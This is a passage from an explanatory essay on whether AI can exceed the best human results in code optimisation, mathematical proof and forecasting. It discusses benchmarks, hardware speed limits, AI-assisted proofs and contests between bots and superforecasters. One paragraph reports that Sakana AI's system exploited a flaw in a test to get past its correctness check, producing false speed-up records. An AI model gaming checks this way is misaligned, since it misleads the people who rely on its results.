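where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 16-hour tasks, and there are no longer ones. If *k* is 1, its horizon is 64 hours. If *k* is 0.5, its horizon is 256 hours. A model that completes nearly all the shorter tasks provides few failures from which to estimate *k*, so the answer depends heavily on guesswork.

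Longer tasks would help, but someone has to time people on them, and paying experts to spend months on test problems is slow and expensive. Even then, a longer horizon would show only that a model can do more of what skilled people can already do. A task that no human can complete can't be placed on the scale, because it has no human completion time.

### Ability that nobody can check

Manheim thinks it will often be impossible to tell when AI systems have become far better than the best humans, because people usually judge them against human answers. He makes an exception for mathematics, where people can check a proof they couldn't have found.

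A measurable outcome may not be enough if the rules of the test limit performance. Manheim says that self-driving cars already have fewer accidents than human drivers but must obey the speed limit. They might also be safer than people at much higher speeds, but their accident record wouldn't show it.

Performance beyond the human level is harder still to show in medical treatment. If an AI system recommends a drug that doctors believe is harmful, they will reject the advice, and nobody will learn whether the drug would have worked. A randomised trial could settle the question by comparing patients who get the recommended drug with patients who get their doctor's choice, even if nobody understood the system's reasons. But an ethics committee would first have to approve a treatment that the doctors believe is harmful.

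## How far beyond the best human results can AI go in code and mathematics?

Superhuman performance at making a program faster is easy to check, because anyone can time the program and test its output. The score, a speed-up factor, also has no fixed maximum. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on each new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

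Mythos Preview's code was therefore about 13 times as fast as the researcher's would be. Anthropic warns against relying on the figure of 52 because it depends on how much the starting code could be improved. If the test had started from the researcher's finished version, the same final program would have scored 13. The ratio between the two final programs would still be 13, so it better measures how much room there is above the researcher's performance.

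The human reference here is one person working for a day or less, which matters a lot because speed-ups multiply. Someone who reached a 4x speed-up on the first day and then doubled the speed on each of the next four days would reach 64x. This may be unrealistic, since improvements usually get harder to find, but Anthropic gives no figure for what a researcher or a team could do in a month. Anthropic also took these measurements itself, on its own models. They are good evidence that the task leaves a lot of room above a skilled person's first day of work, but not that it leaves a lot of room above the best that people could do.

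Code that specialists have already worked on for a long time usually leaves much less room for improvement. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system sped up an important routine in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23% on average, a factor of about 1.2. Google's engineers had already worked hard on that routine. AlphaDev's gains over good human sorting routines were also small.

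### The fastest a program could run

Hardware puts a limit on speed that anyone can calculate. A program has to do a certain amount of arithmetic and move a certain amount of data to and from memory, and the chip can do each only so fast. The two can overlap, so the shortest possible running time is the longer of the two times:

minimum time = max(operations / operations per second, bytes moved / bytes per second)

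Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations and move 3 × 10¹² bytes per second, roughly the speeds of a graphics processor used in AI. A program has to multiply two matrices, which are tables of numbers, with 4,096 rows and columns each. The standard method takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. If each number takes up two bytes, reading both matrices and writing the result moves 3 × 2 × 4,096² bytes, or about 101 million. The arithmetic takes at least 0.137 milliseconds and moving the data takes at least 0.034, so the program needs at least 0.137 milliseconds. If an engineer's program takes 0.18 milliseconds, no rewrite that uses this method can be more than about 1.3 times as fast.

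The minimum time for a broader task can be lower than the sum of the minimums for its separate steps. For example, the program may also have to add a third matrix to the product. Addition needs very little arithmetic but moves another 101 million bytes, so as a separate step it takes at least 0.034 milliseconds, and the two steps together take at least 0.171 milliseconds. A program that adds the third matrix while it computes the product doesn't have to write the product to memory and read it back. Its minimum is 0.137 milliseconds, because the data can move during the arithmetic. Engineers know this technique well, so the human result usually improves too.

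Many benchmarks for this kind of code still compare it with existing software. KernelBench (2025) tests how well models can write faster versions of 250 pieces of code from PyTorch, a standard library for AI, so a model's score depends partly on how good PyTorch already was. In 2026 a team at Nvidia released SOL-ExecBench, which has 235 problems from real AI models. It scores a new program by how much of the gap it closes between a reference program and the calculated hardware limit. Unlike a speedup over existing software, this score has a known maximum, so it can be used to estimate how much room is left. The estimate will usually be too high, because real programs can't keep every part of a chip fully busy.

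A known limit also helps expose false records. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI said its new system made some AI code 10 to 100 times as fast. Users soon found that some of the gains weren't real, and the company admitted that the system had exploited a flaw in the test to avoid the correctness check. If a program appears to run faster than the hardware limit, either the measurement is wrong or the program isn't doing the work that the limit assumes.

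### Matrices and touching balls

The hardware limit for multiplying matrices assumes the standard method, but other methods need fewer operations. The standard method multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as four 2×2 blocks lets his method be applied twice, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers.

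A method from 1970 takes only 46 multiplications, but it relies on *a* × *b* equalling *b* × *a*. That is true of numbers but not of matrices, so people can't apply the method to blocks of a larger matrix as they can with Strassen's. AlphaEvolve broke the record for methods that do work on blocks.

Mathematicians have proved that no such method can use fewer than 34 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48, so the best possible number is between 34 and 48. As a share of the possible improvement over the school method's 64, the headroom above Strassen's 49 was 1/16, or about 6%, if the best possible number is 48, and 15/30, or 50%, if it is 34. Nobody knows whether a method with 47 exists.

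AlphaEvolve also improved a record for the kissing number, which is the maximum number of balls that can touch another ball of the same size without overlapping. The kissing number is 6 in two dimensions and 12 in three. Mathematicians also know the exact number in 8 and 24 dimensions, so there is no room for improvement in those cases. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the previous record. The best proven upper bound was 868, which left room for up to 275 more.

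This gap reflects how little people have proved, and the true headroom could be much smaller. AlphaEvolve's improvement of one ball isn't a good measure of the headroom either. The mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov had added ten balls to the same record in 2022, so adding one more doesn't put AlphaEvolve far ahead of people.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. A match could mean that the known result is already the best possible, or that both AlphaEvolve and people missed a better one. Only a proof that no better result exists can rule out the second possibility.

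### Sixty-eight open problems

In theorem proving, researchers count how many open problems a system can solve, because a proof has no speed-up factor or record to beat. In September 2026 Epoch AI released a set of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 that were still open. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and included only those whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

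A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

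They made further attempts with Astra, mostly without keeping to the same budget or software. Over all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
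| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, from $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. That average over the whole set is a poor guide to the cost of any particular problem, because success depended much more on the problem than on luck. Astra solved two problems on all ten attempts, and failed on 56 others in all 172 attempts.

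Problem 1 shows how far people can be from the limit without knowing it. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best human construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small for large enough *n*, although an older theorem shows that it can't shrink faster than about 1/√*n*. The problem dates from 1931, so 95 years of human work had left unlimited room for improvement on this measure. However, the proof gives no estimate of how large *n* has to be before the new sets beat the old ones.

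By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks solutions from all sources. That is a quarter of the problems within about two months. Many of the solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI in October. The total isn't comparable with the 3% score because it includes every solver and every budget.

Even a perfect mathematician might not solve all 68 conjectures. Some may be impossible to prove or disprove from the standard axioms of mathematics, though nobody knows whether any are.

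### Checking proofs that nobody understands

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could break down and reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that this can happen, and published a written proof and a Lean version. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and that another model took 17 hours to put it into Lean.

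Nobody had independently verified the result when it was announced. Two weeks later, mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed it was technically correct, though they had learned very little from the 166-page manuscript. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) also reports that mathematicians had been closing in on a solution. Martin Hairer, a leading mathematician in the field, said everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

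OpenAI's October release contained more than 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how mathematicians worked through one of the most important results in detail, which they have not done for other recent AI proofs.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Both concern the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. All the points that matter lie in a vertical strip. Under the Riemann hypothesis they are all on the strip's centre line, while under the weaker version they only have to be at least some fixed distance from its edges.

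On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had developed with Claude. The next day, specialists certified that it is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities. Dozens of people ran Alpöge's code without errors, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had checked, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.

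The Lean and Mathlib communities had confirmed that the proof addressed the right statement, although Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that nobody outside the team had done so. That caution still applies to another result, which Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced the same day. Their 79-page paper claims that a fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force, which would be stronger than OpenAI's result. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

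Manheim's point that people can check a proof they couldn't have found now has an extreme example. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize, and that no human yet fully understood the proof. Alpöge wrote that he wasn't expert in the parts Claude had worked out. A result can therefore be far beyond what people understand and still be almost certainly true.

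It is harder to say how far ahead of people these systems are. People might eventually prove any theorem that a machine can prove, so the natural measure of the lead is time. The lead may have been short on Navier–Stokes, and it might be close to zero on the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a 900-page draft proof of the hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with other mathematicians months before. They are still checking it, and if it has a serious gap, the lead could be decades.

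Claude did not work alone on the Riemann hypothesis either. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood, and then Claude "far outpaced" him. Since an expert and an AI system achieved this result together, it should be compared with what an expert can do without AI.

Earlier failures turned out to be poor evidence of a limit. Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis when Anthropic previously asked it to, though it found a new partial result. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

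### Which problems AI solves

The problems that AI has solved are not a random sample of mathematics. Many have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check, which suits a machine that can make thousands of attempts and quickly discard the wrong ones. In July 2026, Alpöge announced that Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture is about when a set of polynomial equations can be reversed, and a computer algebra program can check a proposed counterexample in moments.

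Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems require proving a general statement rather than finding such an object. Lean can check many of these proofs too, so their benchmark can cover more of mathematics than earlier sets of open problems. It still leaves out questions that are hard to state with the definitions in Lean's library.

Requiring proofs in Lean can also make AI look less capable than it is. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, an Erdős problem about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. A model that finds a short proof like this may run out of money before it can write the proof in Lean.

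Neglect is a more serious problem for estimates of headroom. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Solving such a problem shows that there was room above what people had done, but people may not have tried very hard. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. It had instead found existing solutions that Bloom's website didn't list, so there had been no headroom above the best human result on those problems.

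The unit distance conjecture, by contrast, was famous in its field and had been the subject of many papers. Bloom calls AI's solutions to it and two other well-studied problems a watershed. He chose the 68 problems in the benchmark partly to exclude neglected ones, so solutions to problems in it are stronger evidence that there is room above human mathematicians.

Even solutions to famous problems may not require ideas beyond people. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says the quasi-Riemann proof uses many things "that people had toyed with" but never put together. If that is typical, much of the headroom in mathematics exists because one person can combine only so many known ideas and explore only so many dead ends. More people or more patience might then close part of the gap.

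Companies also announce their successes more often than their failures. In August 2026 OpenAI presented solutions to ten open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company's estimate that finding them took about $2,000 worth of computing. This isn't comparable to the $220,000 for five Erdős problems, because the Erdős figure includes all the failures, while OpenAI's covers only the cost of finding these ten solutions. Without knowing how many other problems the company tried, nobody can calculate a success rate. All ten solutions have Lean proofs, but SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

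All of these tests start from a question that someone else has asked. The mathematician Daniel Litt says that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result) is often much harder than proving it. Software can check the proof but not whether the lemma was worth stating. Mathematicians usually find that out years later, from what others manage to do with it.

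## Is there room above the best human forecasters?

It is hard to tell how close the best human forecasters are to the limit of possible accuracy, because an event's outcome doesn't show whether a forecaster gave it the right probability. Narayanan and Kapoor think the best forecasters are very close. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they make the testable prediction that AI won't be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuasion.

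They compare AI with a high human standard. Their prediction applies particularly to teams, especially those with simple automated tools, so an AI system wouldn't refute it by beating a lone expert or a typical member of the public. But they put no number on "meaningfully", so both sides could claim to be right if AI took a small lead.

The AI Futures Project replies that the apparent limit has risen before. In 1980 the best known forecasters were professional pundits. By 2010 they were individual "superforecasters", whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had identified as unusually accurate, and by 2020 they were teams of superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor now put the limit at teams with tools. The Project accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor chose a good example and that there may not be much room left.

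At least one of those steps was large. According to Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. The later steps came from combining people's forecasts and giving forecasters software, which may be harder to repeat. Averaging a team's forecasts cancels out errors that its members don't share, so fewer of those errors remain for the next improvement to remove.

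### ForecastBench

ForecastBench asks people and AI systems for the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have memorised the answers. In July 2026 its organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

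The benchmark has two types of question. Dataset questions come from templates filled in with regularly updated figures, such as share prices. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and more often require judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that the two types count equally towards the overall score, and that the questions with known outcomes are mostly dataset questions with short time horizons.

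The organisers convert the Brier score to a scale on which always guessing even odds scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. Subtracting the square root of the Brier score from 1 gives such a scale. On it, a forecaster who knew that each event had a 70% chance of happening would score only about 54%, because their expected Brier score would be 0.21. The gap between a forecaster's score and 100% is therefore a poor measure of how much room there is to improve.

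The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap this large would occur by chance about 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14–16%. These results don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, because a test with too few questions can also miss real differences.

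Cassi's system was the first named entry to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. On dataset questions, where computers can look up large amounts of data more easily, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecaster median on a preliminary leaderboard. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in 2024, answered different questions from the newest AI systems. The Institute therefore has to estimate how hard each set was. Suppose the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.12 in 2024 and an AI system scores 0.10 in 2026. If the questions are equally hard, the AI system is better. But if the newer questions are easier by 0.03, the superforecasters would have scored 0.09 on them, so the AI system is worse.

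The Institute acknowledges that this kind of estimate becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Superforecasters in 2026 can also use much better AI tools than they could in 2024.

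Another problem with the market questions is that entrants receive the current market price with each question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether any of the 527 entrants had done better than someone who simply copied that price. At least 442 had done worse, and none had clearly done better after allowing for the number of tests. (Without that allowance, about 26 entrants would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if none of the 527 had any skill beyond copying.) Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest, so their near tie may partly reflect the information in the price that both received. The price isn't necessarily the best possible forecast, but nobody on the benchmark has shown that they can improve on it.

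### Bots against professionals

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the fixed human score by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a contest in early 2026 between 173 bots and ten professional forecasters chosen for their record on the site. They had 99 questions in common, on subjects from company filings to petrol prices. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it and see each other's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half, and couldn't see what the professionals had said.

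Metaculus combined the ten professionals into one team. It formed the other team from the ten bots that had scored highest on a separate set of questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The score compares the probabilities that the teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If an event happens after the bots gave it a 60% chance and the professionals gave it 66%, the score is −9.5. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

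| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The interval in the table follows from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. When the bots typically gave 50% to the outcome that occurred, the professionals would have given it about 61% in the second quarter of 2025 and about 50.1% in summer 2026.

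A professional team that can discuss each question is close to the comparison group Narayanan and Kapoor specified. The bots had matched the team but hadn't shown that they could beat it, so the prediction had not been disproved as of December 2026.

The contest is too small to detect a modest lead. In spring, scores on individual questions typically varied by about 18 points. With that much variation, a contest would need about 650 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true average lead of two points. Such a lead would mean giving about 2% more probability to the outcome that occurred, for example 51% instead of 50%. Some people might not consider that difference meaningful.

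The two sides also differed in ways the averages don't show. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots won, it was often by larger margins. The bots were ahead on questions with numerical answers and behind on the others, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. When everyone competed individually, professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four.

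A bigger team of bots didn't do better. The team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals in summer, because weak bots outnumbered strong ones. The result of a comparison between human and AI teams therefore depends heavily on how the organisers choose the teams.

### Luck and speed in the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs an open contest, the Metaculus Cup, with about fifty questions each season. In spring 2026 humans came first and second, and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander reported in July that forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. A bot won it on 5 September, and other bots came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot.

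The change between the two seasons may be mostly luck. If people and bots each make up half of the serious contenders and are equally good, bots will take the top two places about a quarter of the time, and so will people. When Alexander looked at the summer standings partway through the season, only two of the ten leading humans from the spring Cup were in the top ten again. Preseen-Chestnut, one of the leading bots in spring, had fallen to 40th.

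The Cup also rewards speed. Entrants score more the longer their forecasts are close to the right answer, so it helps to forecast early and update whenever there is news. A bot can do this for every question at any hour, while people have to sleep and most have other work.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, writes in Telling the Future (2026) that an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He now thinks AI forecasters are close to the human level, but he describes their tournament performances as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. The human entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world.

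AI is already far ahead of human forecasters on speed and cost. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch offers an AI forecast for a few dollars in ten minutes. This matters to anyone who needs hundreds of forecasts, but it doesn't make each forecast more accurate.

Speed can also produce large profits without much better judgement. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander points out that an AI system can examine hundreds of markets a week and bet on the mispriced ones before other people correct the prices. The developer told him that he couldn't do it again because the supply of easy money was limited. People who lost money with similar bots are also less likely to talk about it.

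### Why a tie doesn't settle it

If AI keeps improving, it will reach the human level whether the ceiling is just above that level or far above it. Both sides should therefore expect a tie at some point, but Narayanan and Kapoor would expect progress to stop soon afterwards, while the AI Futures Project would expect it to continue. Alexander wrote in July that a year would give a good idea of who was right and that two years should be decisive. The bots improved by one point between spring and summer 2026, which is too little to show whether progress is continuing or has levelled off.

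A plateau might not mean that AI has reached the ceiling. De Neufville says forecasting bots still can't read some webpages, are sometimes too confident and make mistakes with probability. He expects at least some of these faults to be easy to fix, which suggests there is room above current systems and therefore above the people they have tied with.

One can also find some room above both sides by looking at how often they disagree. For two forecasters with the same average Brier score, the score of the average of their forecasts is

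Brier score of the average = individual Brier score − (typical difference)² / 4

where the typical difference is the root mean square of the gaps between their probabilities. If bots and professionals typically differ by 10 percentage points, averaging their forecasts lowers the Brier score by 0.0025. If they differ by 20, it lowers it by 0.01. Unless they always agree, neither side can be at the ceiling for the information they have between them.

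Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recommends combining superforecasters with AI. Some forecasters already work this way. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, treats its system as another professional who helps him improve his predictions. If most human teams do the same, they may keep up with the bots for as long as they can use them, even if forecasts can become much more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would then hold only because the human teams used AI, which is probably not what the two meant by simple automated tools.

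### Does a 3% gain mean there is little room?

One argument for a low ceiling comes from the researcher Daniel Reeves. In a 2010 study, he, Sharad Goel and colleagues compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on sports results and cinema takings. The markets were only about 3% better than the models for sports and 6% better for films. Reeves suggests that the simple models may already have been close to the best possible forecast, with only irreducible error left. Alexander discusses the study in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026).

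The percentages are reductions in root mean squared error, which for yes-or-no events is the square root of the Brier score. A 3% reduction in this error reduces the Brier score by about 6%. How much of the available room that takes up depends on the irreducible error, as this example shows for a model with a Brier score of 0.22:

| Irreducible error | Room above the model | Gain from the market | Share of the room used |
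|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.013 | 8% |

Without an independent estimate of the irreducible error, we can't tell from the 3% gain whether the market has made most of the possible improvement or hardly any of it.

Alexander also suggests comparing the market's gain with the gain from adding both teams' records to a model that uses only home advantage. In the sports data, adding the records brought a gain only twice as large as the market's further gain over the simple model, which used both. If knowing how good the teams are improves the forecast so little on this measure, a small percentage can represent a lot of knowledge.

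He also argues that sport is unusual because organisers deliberately make it hard to predict. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, since few people would watch a contest with an obvious winner. For films, the simple model already had data on how many screens were showing each one and how often people searched for it, so it could distinguish an independent film from a blockbuster.

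Geopolitical questions are more predictable than sports. Alexander calculates that prediction markets beat a 50% guess by 0.04 Brier points in the sports study, while Metaculus's professionals beat it by 0.13. The sports study therefore can't be used to set a limit on how well people can forecast geopolitics.

However, this doesn't show that there is room above the professionals. A 50% guess always has a Brier score of 0.25, so the professionals' improvement of 0.13 gives them a score of 0.12. If every question had a true chance of either 14% or 86%, a perfect forecaster would also score 0.12, and the professionals would already be at the ceiling. They may have removed more uncertainty than the sports markets only because their questions had more that could be removed.

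The similarity of the study's results across methods is better evidence for Reeves. The markets combined many traders' judgements, while the models used a few public statistics. As in the Fragile Families Challenge, similar results from such different methods suggest a shared limit. But the evidence is from sports and films, and the study compares only methods available in 2010.

Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans. To estimate how far, he uses a scale based on Metaculus's scores, with these rough reference points:

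| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best standard AI model | 20 |
| Crowd of forecasters | 25 |
| Best specialised AI system | 30 |
| Professional superforecasters | 35 |
| Best team in ideal conditions | 40–50 |
| Perfect score | 100 |

He then assumes that the step from the best humans to the best AI will be as large as an earlier step. AI will reach about 56 if the step matches the one from simple models to prediction markets, and about 65 if it matches the one from ordinary superforecasters to Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters. With these values as ceilings, headroom above professional superforecasters would be 28% or 35% of the range above random guessing. A ceiling of 100 would give 54%, but this would count all the irreducible error as room for improvement.

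These are guesses about what a normal-sized advance would look like. We can't tell from past steps where the limit is, and the Samotsvety figure relies on the team's own account of its results, which Alexander calls generous. But the estimates show that AI could improve substantially without doing anything miraculous.

### Conditional and causal questions

In most of these tests, forecasters predict whether an event will happen by a given date, but policymakers often need to know what will happen if they choose one policy rather than another. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, for example a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election.

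It is much less certain how AI compares with human forecasters on these questions. In a November 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. They were preparing a new test, with results due in a few months.

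Conditional forecasts are also hard to test, because they can be scored only if the condition comes true. If the conditions typically have a 10% chance, researchers need about 1,000 questions to get 100 they can score. Even then, they can't observe what would have happened after the other choice.

A correct conditional forecast may still not answer the policymaker's question. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before an election. The Democrats have a 70% chance of winning if it is bad and a 30% chance if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has an 80% chance of being bad the next year, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. The chance of a bad economy next year is then

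after a Democratic win: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%

after a Republican win: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%

A perfect forecaster would report this gap of 24 percentage points, even though the election result doesn't affect the economy. The gap exists because a bad economy both helps the Democrats and tends to persist.

Forecasting separately for each state of the economy before the election removes the gap, because the chance is then 80% or 20% whoever wins. Real questions have many such background factors. Ten factors with two possible values each have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people to consider one by one but not for an AI system. So there could be a lot of room above human panels on causal questions, if the AI system's individual forecasts are good and it includes the factors that matter.

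At least one company tries something like this, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing the idea with Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the decision's effect directly. The game is much simpler than the world, but researchers can at least use it to check whether an AI system that is good at ordinary forecasts is also good at causal ones.

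### Forecasts over years and decades

The summer Metaculus Cup had a time horizon of about four months. Riviere thinks human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this.

Alexander asked for the chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she interpreted the wording. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake. If the rate doesn't halve, the two systems will get Brier scores of 0.0049 and 0.0077, so even the 2040 result will be little help in judging which system is better.

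Lack of practice, as well as irreducible error, could explain why people forecast poorly over long periods. AI developers can give their systems much more practice by showing them only the information available at some past date, asking about later events, and repeating the exercise with different instructions. This only works if the system doesn't already know the outcome. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus researchers say they distrust claims of superforecaster-level accuracy from such tests because information about the outcome often leaks in. Alexander says the ideal test of long-range forecasting would be to remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and ask it to predict them.

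He suspects that some long-range questions have much less irreducible error than sport. Someone who fully understood AI and economics might be able to say almost for certain whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That may be too optimistic, because the answer also depends on future wars, elections and laws. But an event's distance in time doesn't by itself determine how predictable it is, since astronomers can predict an eclipse decades ahead and nobody can reliably predict tomorrow's coin toss.

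Forecasts of AI progress show that the human forecasters usually used as a benchmark can be much less accurate than is possible. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. Good forecasters should be wrong about one in twenty predictions like that, but Alexander says they have underestimated AI progress every year. Some of the experts he spoke to regard this as a single error that affected many related questions. Others suspect that starting from past rates of change works badly for AI, though it works well in most fields.

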